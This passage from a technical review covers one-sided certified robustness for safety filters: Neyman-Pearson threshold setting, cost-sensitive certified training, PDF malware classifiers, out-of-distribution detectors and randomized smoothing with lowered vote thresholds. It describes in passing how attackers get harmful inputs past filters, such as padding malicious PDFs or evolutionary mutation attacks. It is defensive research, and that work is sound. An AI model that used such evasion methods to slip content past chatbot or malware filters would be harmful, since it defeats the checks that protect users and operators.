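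A threshold that meets the cap on a test sample can still exceed it on new inputs. Suppose an operator takes 100 harmful inputs and sets the threshold so that it misses exactly five. If the inputs are independent draws, the true miss rate still has a 44% chance of exceeding 5%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that this common practice often produces error rates well above the cap. Its algorithm works with any scoring classifier and chooses the threshold by rank among held-out scores. To be 95% sure of a miss rate below 5%, the operator could allow only two misses in 100, and would need at least 59 harmful inputs to set any threshold this way. The same calculation works with proven lower bounds in place of ordinary scores.

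Two 2026 papers extend the method to systems with more than two outcomes. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* caps the errors on whichever classes the designer selects, such as malignant tumours. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* uses two thresholds and leaves inputs between them undecided, as a filter does when it escalates uncertain cases. Its guarantee holds even if the proportion of harmful inputs changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class must stay the same. An attacker who edits harmful inputs violates that condition. Using certified scores for harmful inputs solves this problem as long as the edits stay within the perturbation set.

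Game theorists have studied the attacker directly. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013) fixes one error rate and has a defender and an attacker compete over the other error rate. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) limits the defender to rules with a false-alarm rate below a cap, which is closer to how chatbot operators work.

Capping false alarms in the worked example at Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 0.1% gives a threshold of 1.09. The filter then detects 82% of harmful inputs when there is no attacker, and certifies 66% at e = 0.5 and 46% at e = 1. One-sided certification doesn't remove this drop from 82%, because the drop comes entirely from the margin for harmful inputs.

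### What two-sided certified training costs

The most detailed evidence on the drawbacks of robustness training comes from image recognition, where researchers train networks to resist attacks on every class. Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. The resulting networks resist known attacks fairly well, but verification tools can rarely prove anything about them. Certified training also uses bounds on the network's worst-case output, which makes proofs possible but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

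Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combine the two methods in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially. A "student" network of the same design then learns to reproduce the teacher's answers on attacked images, while a second part of the training objective tightens the student's interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 2 levels out of 255. The student had a clean accuracy of 79.2% and was certifiably correct on 65.1% of images. The teacher had a clean accuracy of 88.7%, but the verification tool couldn't certify any of the first ten images it tried within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

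De Palma (2026) reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that a similar method reached a clean accuracy of 81.6% and a certified accuracy of 64.4% on the same test. The first three rows of the table below show the results of Melis and colleagues, and the last row shows De Palma's.

| Images and largest change per colour value | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy, certifiable network | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained teacher |
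|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 65.1% | 79.2% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 35.8% | 53.7% | 73.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 28.2% | 40.1% | 46.8% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1 level | 14.1% | 28.6% | 40.3% |

The certifiable networks were 7 to 20 percentage points less accurate on clean images than their teachers. On CIFAR-10, they also did slightly worse against actual attacks. At 2 levels, the student network from Melis and colleagues classified 68.4% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks, compared with 72.4% for its teacher. An operator who chose the student would gain a proof but lose some resistance to known attacks.

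The loss of clean accuracy used to be much larger. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found gaps in clean accuracy between certified and adversarial training of up to 25 points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on TinyImageNet. They used different networks, so the comparison with the 2026 results is rough. The gap widened when attacks were allowed larger changes and, in artificial data, when the classes were closer together. Both conditions make it harder to tell whether an attack could switch a given neuron on or off, and the bounds are loosest for neurons where this is uncertain. Text filters may face the same difficulty, since a harmful request and a benign one can differ by a few words.

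Training for robustness can lower clean accuracy even when the architecture suits certification. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes a design that reached 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained for accuracy. When trained for robustness, it reached 74% clean accuracy and 64.3% certified accuracy. The aim of a one-sided objective would be to recover part of the 17.5-point loss in clean accuracy.

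Larger networks and more data can also recover accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built *LipNeXt* from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, which limits how far a small change can move the output. On CIFAR-10, it reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy for changes of ℓ2 size up to 36/255 (about 0.14). A network twice as large, trained with additional artificial images, reached 92.7% and 81.7%. Any comparison of one-sided and two-sided training therefore has to use the same data and network size for both, because otherwise gains from those factors may be mistaken for gains from one-sided training.

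High-resolution photographs remain difficult. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at the same small radius, but only 41.0% and 22.4% at radius 1.0. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had already done better at radius 1.0 in 2019, though its certificates are only probabilistic.

Two-sided certification currently lowers accuracy by these amounts, but a one-sided filter couldn't recover all of the loss because it would still have to protect harmful verdicts. The tests also average over many classes, none of them harmful or benign, so a nine-point loss in clean accuracy could correspond to a much larger or smaller loss in the benign pass rate.

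### Robust training affects classes unequally

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) estimates certified robustness separately for each class. Among 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, "cat" was the least robust class in 13 and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" was the most robust in ten. In one network, the average certified change was 0.22 for cats and 0.65 for automobiles.

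Shah and colleagues found larger gaps between the best and worst classes in networks with higher average robustness. But in their results, inequality relative to the average was lowest in the most robust networks. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, was between 0.11 and 0.14 for the five highest-scoring networks and between 0.19 and 0.33 for the five lowest-scoring. Weak classes therefore don't necessarily get a smaller share of the total robustness when a network is more robust.

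Networks do worse on cats because cats resemble several other classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) shows that networks confuse similar classes more often, and argues that standard adversarial training makes this worse by treating all classes alike. A safety filter might similarly confuse a nurse's questions about overdoses or a programmer's questions about malware with harmful requests. The filter could block many of these questions and still have a good average pass rate on benign inputs.

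Randomized smoothing has a similar problem, which Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) describe in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. When they raised the noise level on CIFAR-10 from 0.12 to 1.0, accuracy fell from 93% to 73% on the best class and from 68% to 21% on the worst. They trained the networks with the same noise, so unfamiliarity with noisy images doesn't explain the difference.

Mohapatra and colleagues explain this geometrically. If other classes surround a class, noise moves many copies of its inputs across the boundary, where they count as votes for the wrong class. As the noise increases, the region that the smoothed classifier assigns to the surrounded class shrinks and can disappear. In a filter, this would cause more misses if benign inputs surround harmful ones, and more false alarms if harmful inputs surround benign ones. An operator can't tell from overall accuracy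 which has happened.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of one-sided certification compares the two systems' benign pass rates under the same perturbation set and at the same certified detection rate.

The perturbation sets have to match because similar-looking results can involve very different attackers, as with the certified accuracies of 65.1% and 73.2% on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 2 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.43. That is three times the radius in the *LipNeXt* result, so the higher figure isn't evidence of a better method.

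Small differences in certified detection can also greatly change the number of false alarms on harmless inputs. In the worked example at e = 0.5, lowering the required certified detection rate from 95% to 90% cuts false alarms from 3.2% to 1.3% with no change to the model. Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods at equal accuracy on both classes, but this doesn't rule out such an effect, because the methods' certified detection rates may still differ.

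Each system's rates should reflect what it does with uncertified inputs. If it blocks them, the tester should count them as blocked in both the certified detection rate and the benign pass rate. If it escalates them, the tester should report the escalated share separately, since a delayed request is neither a normal pass nor a block. The tester should choose each threshold on one set of inputs and measure the rates on another, ideally at a false-alarm rate that a real operator would accept.

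## Training against costly errors with bounds on the score

Zhang and Evans produced the first one-sided certificates for neural networks by building the attacker's aims into training. They started with a two-sided method that trains a network on provable bounds, and kept only the bounds that guard against changes worth preventing, as determined by a table of costs.

### The cost matrix and two measures based on it

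Each row of a cost matrix stands for the true class of an input, and each column for a class that an attacker might turn it into. For the mail filter that sorts attachments into ransomware, spyware and benign files, the matrix might look like this (the costs are made up):

| True class | Turned into ransomware | Turned into spyware | Turned into benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | – | 0 | 10 |
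| Spyware | 0 | – | 4 |
| Benign | 0 | 0 | – |

The zeros in the bottom row make the guarantee one-sided. The other two zeros are there because the filter blocks ransomware and spyware alike.

The network gives every class a score and picks the highest. The margin between the true class and a target class is the difference between their scores. Zhang and Evans compute a lower bound J on this margin over all permitted changes, and they count an input as certified if J is at least zero for every target with a nonzero cost.

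Their first measure, cost-sensitive robust error, is the share of inputs that lack this certificate, among inputs whose class has a nonzero cost somewhere in its row. The second, robust cost, is the total cost of all the targets that the bounds fail to rule out for the same inputs, divided by the number of inputs.

Suppose the test set contains 100 ransomware and 100 spyware files, and a filter fails to certify 12 of the ransomware files and 20 of the spyware files. Its cost-sensitive robust error is 32 out of 200, or 16%, and its robust cost is (12 × 10 + 20 × 4) / 200 = 1.0. A second filter that fails to certify 16 ransomware and 12 spyware files has a lower error, 14%, but a higher robust cost, 1.04. Benign files don't affect either measure.

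In this example, the cost-sensitive robust error is roughly one minus the certified detection rate. It can be a little higher, because a ransomware file that the network classifies as spyware may fail the test even though the filter would still block it.

### Turning the bound into a training penalty

Zhang and Evans take their bound from a 2018 method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. If ẑ is the value going into a unit and z the value coming out, then z = max(ẑ, 0). This kink makes the exact worst case hard to compute, so the method replaces it with a triangle. When ẑ can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the triangle contains all the points with

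$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

For example, if ẑ lies between −1 and 3, a real unit outputs 0 when ẑ is 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. The relaxed network can therefore produce every output of the real network and some extra ones, so its smallest margin is a lower bound on the real network's smallest margin.

Finding the smallest margin of the relaxed network is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving one for every input and target at every training step would take too long. However, each of these linear programs has a dual, a maximization problem in which every permissible solution gives a value at or below the original minimum. Wong and Kolter construct one such solution by running a second network that uses the same weights. Its value, J, is always a valid lower bound on the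 margin, though it may not be the best one available, and gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise it.

The training objective of Zhang and Evans is to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{j}\frac{\delta_j}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j'\in\Omega_j}C_{jj'}\,e^{-J(x_i,\,j\to j')}\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on all N unaltered training inputs, both harmful and benign. The second is the robustness penalty. Ω_j contains the targets with a nonzero cost for class j, and δ_j is zero if Ω_j is empty, so benign inputs add nothing to the penalty. Dividing by N_j, the number of inputs in class j, gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. The constant α sets the weight of robustness relative to clean accuracy.

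Each costly target contributes its cost C times e^(−J) inside the logarithm. With a single target of cost 1, the penalty is 0.13 when J is 2, 0.69 when J is 0 and 2.13 when J is −2. Raising the cost to 10 has the same effect as subtracting 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, from J. A target with a higher cost therefore needs a wider margin to get the same penalty, and training keeps pushing J up for high-cost targets even after the certificate holds.

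### Results on digits and small photographs

Zhang and Evans tested the method on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 in MNIST, and each colour value by up to 2 levels out of 255 in CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained a network with Wong and Kolter's method to resist every change of class. That network's clean error was 3.39% on MNIST and 31.80% on CIFAR-10. In the table of selected results, "Uncertified" is the cost-sensitive robust error.

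| Change to prevent | Clean error, cost-sensitive | Uncertified, two-sided | Uncertified, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 into 9 | 3.00% | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: 8 into any other digit | 3.37% | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: any other digit into 1 | 3.29% | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST: even digits into any other | 2.82% | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10: frog into bird | 27.88% | 19.90% | 1.20% |
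| CIFAR-10: dog into anything else | 30.69% | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10: animals into vehicles | 26.65% | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| CIFAR-10: vehicles into animals | 27.60% | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The number of uncertified inputs fell in every test, usually by more when the matrix had fewer nonzero costs. The test most like a safety filter protects animal images from being altered so that they are classified as vehicles. If we treat animals as harmful and vehicles as benign, certified detection rose from about 83% to 93%, and clean error fell by five percentage points. But clean error also counts mistakes between two animals, such as a cat classified as a dog, so it doesn't show how often benign inputs pass.

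Zhang and Evans also tried graded costs, loosely modelled on someone who forges cheques by making digits larger. Changing a 1 to a 2 had a cost of 1, and changing it to a 9 had a cost of 64. Their cost-sensitive training gave a robust cost of 0.92, compared with 1.98 for two-sided training. A standard cost-sensitive classifier, which ignores attackers, made fewer high-cost mistakes on untampered digits than an ordinary network. Both had a robust cost of 85.2, which is the value when a network certifies nothing.

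In the same test, an ordinary network had a clean error of 0.91%. Two-sided training raised this to 3.49%, and cost-sensitive training to 3.38%, so making the training one-sided recovered only about a twentieth of the lost accuracy. This probably understates what the method can do, because Zhang and Evans chose the α that left the fewest inputs uncertified while keeping validation error below 4% (or 35% on CIFAR-10). Under that rule, they would choose a slightly more robust model over a much more accurate one.

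Some of the five-point gain on CIFAR-10 may come from the separate term for unaltered inputs and the tunable α, which the two-sided objective lacked. A fairer test would have given the two-sided method both.

### Better bounds since 2019

These early results are for small networks, and certified training methods have changed since. Melis and colleagues report that training with tight linear relaxations, like the triangle above, consistently gives worse networks than training with loose interval bounds. One explanation is that tighter relaxations make the objective less smooth and harder to optimize. The leading methods now combine interval bounds with adversarial training.

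Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue against judging a training method by a single choice of settings, since every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched the settings automatically and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. They found that many published results were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than it had seemed, especially for larger changes to the input. The same criticism applies to Zhang and Evans, who compared one two-sided model with one tuned model per task.

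Both 2026 papers treat all classes alike. A cost matrix would be easy to add to the newer objectives, because it only determines which margins to bound and doesn't depend on how the bound is computed. Later work on unequal costs has mostly used randomized smoothing, which can handle larger networks.

### Malicious PDF files

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used interval bounds to train one-sided filters for PDF files in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. A PDF's contents form a tree with branches for pages, metadata, scripts and so on. They described each file by 3,514 yes-or-no features, which record whether particular paths exist in the tree. They measured a change by how many of the 42 possible branches under the root it affects, regardless of the branches' size. An attacker who pads a malicious file with pages from a benign document changes only one branch, but may switch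 on as many as 1,195 features.

This kind of change is easy to express as ranges. If the attacker can insert anything into the pages branch, every missing feature in that branch gets the range 0 to 1, and all other features keep their values. A refined form of interval analysis then carries the ranges through the network and bounds the worst-case loss. Chen and colleagues added this worst-case loss to the ordinary loss with equal weight. Except in some ensembles and monotone classifiers, they did so only for malicious files.

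The training set had about 13,000 files and the test set about 6,000. The last three columns of the table show the share of malicious test files whose verdict provably survives any deletion within one branch, any insertion within one branch, and any insertion anywhere, respectively.

| Training | Accuracy | False alarms | Deletion, one branch | Insertion, one branch | Insertion anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
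| Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 0% |
| One branch deleted or inserted | 99.74% | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Insertion anywhere | 99.14% | 1.93% | 62.68% | 91.86% | 99.21% |
| All three | 99.15% | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

Accuracy barely changed, but the false-alarm rate rose eightfold in the second row, from 2 of the 2,698 benign test files to 15, and by a factor of about 27 in the last two rows, to about 50 files. Even the second row's rate of 0.56% is more than five times the 0.1% to which Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their chatbot filter. The files were also unusually easy to tell apart, as the ordinary network's accuracy shows.

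Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the attacker's freedom to change files. The more an attacker can add to a malicious file, the more its features resemble those of a benign one, so a filter that must block all such versions will also block some benign files. They therefore kept the perturbation sets small. When earlier researchers retrained malware filters on evasive samples without tightly limiting the changes, false-alarm rates reached 85% for PDFs and 67% for Android apps.

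No network was trained the same way but with benign files protected too, so the results don't isolate the effect of one-sidedness. The closest comparison is an ensemble that checks each file with different branches removed, and whose training included altered copies of both malicious and benign files. It had a lower false-alarm rate than the one-sided network in the second row (0.26%) and similar certified rates for changes to one branch (97.22% and 99.97%). The one-sided network was more robust overall, with a certified rate of 85% for deletions in two branches, compared with 7% for the ensemble.

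Chen and colleagues also tried attacks outside the certified sets. An evolutionary attack mutated real malicious PDFs and checked that they still worked. It eventually got every file past the network in the second row, but needed up to 475 feature changes, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. Another attack inserted malicious payloads into a benign PDF. All 250 of the resulting files got past both of these networks, but the network in the last row caught about half.

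Certifying benign verdicts in the usual way would make the payload attack worse. If a classifier is proven to keep labeling a PDF benign after any insertion, it will also label the PDF benign after someone inserts an exploit. A two-sided guarantee is therefore unsafe for changes of this kind.

### Unfamiliar images

Researchers who study unfamiliar inputs have used the same one-sided approach and reported clean accuracy alongside that of an uncertified network. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels to any image, often with high confidence. If it had low confidence on unfamiliar images, meaning those unlike its training data, an operator could reject them or pass them to a human. But an attacker might alter an unfamiliar image to raise the classifier's confidence. Unfamiliar images correspond to harmful inputs here, and familiar images to benign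 ones.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced a training method called GOOD. For unfamiliar images, GOOD computes interval bounds on the differences between class scores and penalizes the largest, which keeps confidence low under every permitted change. For familiar images, it uses the ordinary loss, which gives them no such protection.

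The GOOD networks had to be fairly shallow, because interval bounds loosen with depth. ProoD, from Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoids this by splitting the work between two networks. A small certified detector estimates the probability q that an image is familiar, and an ordinary classifier of any size sorts the familiar images. With K classes, the combined probability of class y is

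$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{classifier}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}.$$

When q is low, all classes get nearly equal probabilities, whatever the classifier outputs. With ten classes, a proof that q stays below 0.2 guarantees that the confidence stays below 0.28.

If g is the detector's raw score for familiarity, x₁ to x_N are familiar images and z₁ to z_M unfamiliar ones, the detector's training minimizes

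$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x_r)}\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s}\log\big(1+e^{\bar g(z_s)}\big).$$

Here ḡ(z) is the interval upper bound on g over all permitted changes to z. The first sum uses plain scores and the second uses worst-case scores, so the objective is one-sided, as a safety filter requires: it trains for robustness only against harmful inputs being passed off as harmless.

Clean accuracy hardly suffered under either method:

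| Familiar images | Method | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, one-sided certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | GOOD | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| SVHN house numbers | GOOD | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | GOOD | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 95.01% | 94.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 77.38% | 77.16% |
| Animals from ImageNet | ProoD | 96.34% | 97.25% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues contrast this with networks that others trained with interval bounds to protect the familiar images. Those networks reached 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 85.2% on SVHN, even though they had to withstand smaller changes. In ProoD, a designer can add the detector to a finished classifier without changing its accuracy, because the formula preserves the ranking of the classes.

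This is weaker evidence that one-sided certification preserves accuracy than it first appears, because the accuracy in the table measures how well the system tells familiar images apart (a cat from a dog, for instance), and the certificate does not concern that task. A benign pass rate corresponds instead to how well the system separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

GOOD separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones less well than an ordinary network did, even with no attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured separation by the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 50%. They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other kinds of object, as the unfamiliar ones. GOOD scored 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary network and 92.4% for an uncertified network trained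 for low confidence on unfamiliar images.

ProoD separated unaltered familiar and unfamiliar images about as well as an uncertified detector, but its guarantee was too weak to use. Meinke and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 1% of its range. In the main tests, they could certify at most 0.1% of unfamiliar images as rejected, and usually none. Actual attacks got at least 98.7% of the images through, so loose bounds aren't the main reason for the low certified rates. The certified detector on its own reached certified rates of up to 36%, but it also missed far more unaltered images. To preserve ordinary performance, they had added a constant to the certified detector's score after training, which makes every image look more familiar. They say that no existing method gives a useful guarantee at a fixed threshold.

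They left familiar images unprotected because protecting them usually lowers accuracy, and because a familiar image with strange alterations arguably should count as unfamiliar. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), however, criticize some uncertified detectors for resisting attacks in only one direction. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, they present a detector that resists attacks in both directions. They tested it against attacks but offer no certificate.

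### When harmful and benign inputs look alike

A safety filter only decides whether an input is harmful, so it has no separate task whose accuracy the designer could preserve. An operator could copy ProoD by running a certified detector alongside an ordinary filter and blocking whatever either one flags. But all the certified detections would come from the detector, and the combined system could never pass a larger share of benign inputs than the detector does alone.

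Harmful and harmless inputs may also be much harder to separate than house numbers and photographs. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained GOOD on house numbers, it separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs 99.7% of the time, and at least 98.1% was guaranteed under attack. When they trained it on handwritten digits and tested it on handwritten letters, it separated unaltered images 99.0% of the time, but only 3.3% was guaranteed under attack. Actual attacks reduced its success rate to 53.8%, close to guessing. Some letters, such as l and i, look the same as digits even to people, and harmful and benign requests to a chatbot can be just as similar.

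The low separation on CIFAR-10 had a similar cause. Some of the unfamiliar training images showed CIFAR-10 objects, and the network could keep its confidence low on those only by lowering it on familiar images too. In a safety filter, the equivalent would be blocking more benign inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues eased the problem by applying the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of unfamiliar images in each batch and an ordinary penalty to the rest. Separation on unaltered images recovered from 70.0% to 85.6%, but guaranteed separation fell from 54.2% to 42.3%. Training a filter this way would apply only the ordinary penalty to the harmful inputs that most resemble benign ones, which an attacker would probably try first.

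## Randomized smoothing with unequal costs and shifted thresholds

Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks than the output bounds of Zhang and Evans and of Chen and colleagues, and it is easy to make one-sided. Ordinary smoothing blocks an input when most of its noisy copies are classified as harmful, but a filter could block it when as few as a tenth of them are.

### Lowering the vote threshold

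Let p be the share of noisy copies of an input that the underlying classifier judges harmful, and suppose the filter blocks the input when p is at least t. Ordinary smoothing sets t at 0.5. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no change with an ℓ2 size below R can get a blocked input passed, where

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(t)\right).$$

The formula follows from a result in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, where Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) proved that moving an input by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ. A function whose change is limited in proportion to distance is called Lipschitz. To get the input passed, the attacker has to bring Φ⁻¹(p) below Φ⁻¹(t), which requires moving the input by at least σ times the initial difference between them.

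To see where the limit comes from, take σ = 1 and let the attacker move the input x in a direction u. Let f be 1 where the underlying classifier says harmful and 0 elsewhere, and let X be the random noise. Then p changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+X)\,(X\cdot u)\right].$$

Copies that the noise has pushed along u count positively in this average, and copies pushed the other way count negatively. For a given p, the rate is therefore highest when the copies judged harmful are exactly those furthest along u, so that the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to u. The rate then equals the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p). The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is one divided by that height, so the product of the two is 1, and Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1. With noise of size σ, the limit becomes 1/σ. A classifier with a flat boundary reaches this limit everywhere, so the radius is as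 tight as the standard one.

The table shows what happens to four inputs when σ is 0.5 and the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Share of copies judged harmful | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Blocked, radius 1.16 | Blocked, radius 1.80 |
| 0.90 | Blocked, radius 0.64 | Blocked, radius 1.28 |
| 0.30 | Passed | Blocked, radius 0.38 |
| 0.02 | Passed, radius 1.03 | Passed, radius 0.39 |

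The lower threshold adds 0.64 to the radius of every harmful input that the filter already blocked and subtracts 0.64 from the radius of every benign input that it still passes. The reduction in benign radii doesn't matter for a one-sided filter, which only needs to certify harmful inputs. The drawback is that the filter now blocks every benign input with p between 0.1 and 0.5.

The number of benign inputs in that range depends on the classifier. If the harm score is Φ⁻¹(p), an attack of size d can shift it by at most d/σ. An attack of size 0.5 against noise of σ = 0.5 therefore has a largest shift of e = 1. In the earlier worked example with two margins, the one-sided filter passed 91.2% of benign inputs at that value of e. More noise reduces e but also makes harmful and benign inputs harder to tell apart.

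An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms may need a threshold above 0.5. The formula still holds, but the radii shrink. At a threshold of 0.8, an input with p = 0.9 has a radius of 0.22. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) uses such thresholds in a chain of smoothed classifiers, each of which gives no answer unless one class gets more than the required share of votes.

Lower thresholds also require less sampling. A filter can only estimate p, and even if all of 100,000 copies look harmful, the estimate establishes only that p is above 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence. With σ at 0.5, this caps the radius at 1.91 for a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, 1,000 copies are enough for a cap of 1.87.

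### Ignoring harmless confusions

If a filter has more than two classes, its designer can also enlarge the certificate by ignoring changes that cost nothing. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted the cost matrix of Zhang and Evans to smoothing in this way. The standard radius compares the winning class with the runner-up, whichever class that is. Their groupwise radius compares it only with the strongest class in Ω, the set of classes with a nonzero cost:

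$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{k\in\Omega} p_k\Big)\right).$$

Here p_A is the winning class's share of the votes and p_k is class k's share. A pairwise radius gives the same guarantee for a single target class, so the designer can add up different costs for different targets.

In the earlier example, a mail filter sorts attachments into ransomware, spyware and benign files. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that 70% of the noisy copies of a ransomware file look like ransomware, 25% like spyware and 5% like benign files. The standard radius is 0.30, because spyware is the runner-up. If only a benign verdict has a cost, the groupwise radius is 0.54.

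Xin and colleagues proved that the pairwise radius is never smaller than the groupwise radius, which is never smaller than the standard one. This holds because all three formulas subtract a term for the attacker's strongest target, and removing classes from the list of targets never raises that term.

The effect can be large even when training ignores costs. Xin and colleagues trained a network this way on noisy CIFAR-10 images, then certified its predictions on cats for changes of ℓ2 size up to 0.5. The network was certifiably correct on 22.3% of cats when every other class counted as a costly target, 33.6% when only birds, deer and dogs counted, and 50.4% when only dogs did.

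Most safety filters, however, have only two classes. A harmful input can then only be misclassified as benign, so all three radii equal σΦ⁻¹(p), and any gain has to come from a different threshold or different training.

A filter with several harmful classes can certify a larger radius by merging them. In the mail example, 95% of the copies fall into the two harmful classes combined. If the filter blocks whenever these classes together get at least half of the votes, the radius is 0.82, compared with 0.54 under the groupwise formula. The merged filter blocks a few more benign files, because a benign file now needs more than half of the votes to pass instead of just the largest share.

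### Estimating the radius from samples

The algorithm of Xin and colleagues first classifies a small batch of noisy copies to find the winning class. It then classifies a larger batch, counts the votes and computes two estimates of the radius. The standard estimate takes a lower confidence bound on the winner's share and assumes that all the remaining votes could belong to a single rival. The other also puts an upper confidence bound on the share of each costly class.

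Bounding more quantities creates more chances of error, so if the acceptable error rate is α, the algorithm allots α/2 to the winner's share and divides the other α/2 equally among the costly classes. This makes each bound a little looser than it would be alone. When the runner-up is itself a costly class, the cost-sensitive estimate can be smaller than the standard one, even though the true cost-sensitive radius is at least as large as the standard radius. The algorithm therefore returns the larger estimate. For cats, the standard estimate was larger in 1% to 2% of cases with one costly target, and in about 20% with nine.

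Choosing the larger estimate slightly weakens the guarantee, because either estimate could be wrong. By the union bound, an intended error rate of 0.1% could become as much as 0.15%. An operator could correct this by using a slightly smaller α.

### Training for larger radii

Xin and colleagues also trained networks to have larger radii where errors are costly. Their training objective has an ordinary loss on noisy copies of every image, plus a margin loss

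$$\max(\gamma - r,\,0) \quad \text{for } 0 \le r \le \gamma,$$

where r is an estimate of the certified radius. A correctly classified image adds to this loss until its radius reaches γ. Misclassified images are left to the ordinary loss. Vote counts change in jumps, which gradient descent can't use, so the estimate replaces them with the average of the network's predicted probabilities.

For images in a sensitive class, the objective multiplies each target's margin loss by its cost and uses a larger γ (16, compared with 4 for other classes), so training keeps enlarging those images' radii for longer. Unlike the objective of Zhang and Evans, it also rewards some robustness in the other classes.

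The main test on CIFAR-10 made cats the sensitive class and assigned the same cost to misclassifying a cat as any other class. The last column of the table shows the share of cats that each network classified correctly with a certified radius above 0.5. MACER is an earlier method that enlarges the certified radii of all classes alike, and SmoothAdv trains on attacked images.

| Training | Accuracy, all classes | Cats certified |
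|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| SmoothAdv | 66.9% | 27.1% |
| MACER | 65.9% | 27.3% |
| Gaussian noise, extra weight on cats | 64.2% | 50.6% |
| SmoothAdv, extra weight on cats | 66.1% | 53.5% |
| Margin loss with costs | 67.5% | 54.8% |

All nine other classes were costly targets, so the groupwise and standard radii were equal and the whole gain came from training. Most of it came from giving cats more weight in SmoothAdv's training, which raised their certified share from 27.1% to 53.5%. The new margin loss added just over a percentage point and slightly improved accuracy.

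The margin loss had a clearer advantage when the only error that mattered was mistaking a cat for a dog. It certified 92.4% of cats, compared with 80.4% for the reweighted version of SmoothAdv and 58.0% for the best method that ignored costs.

Whether accuracy stays nearly constant depends on how heavily training weights robustness. Xin and colleagues chose settings that kept accuracy close to that of the cost-blind methods. When they raised the weight of the margin terms from 1 to 6, the certified share of cats rose from 22% to 81%, but overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

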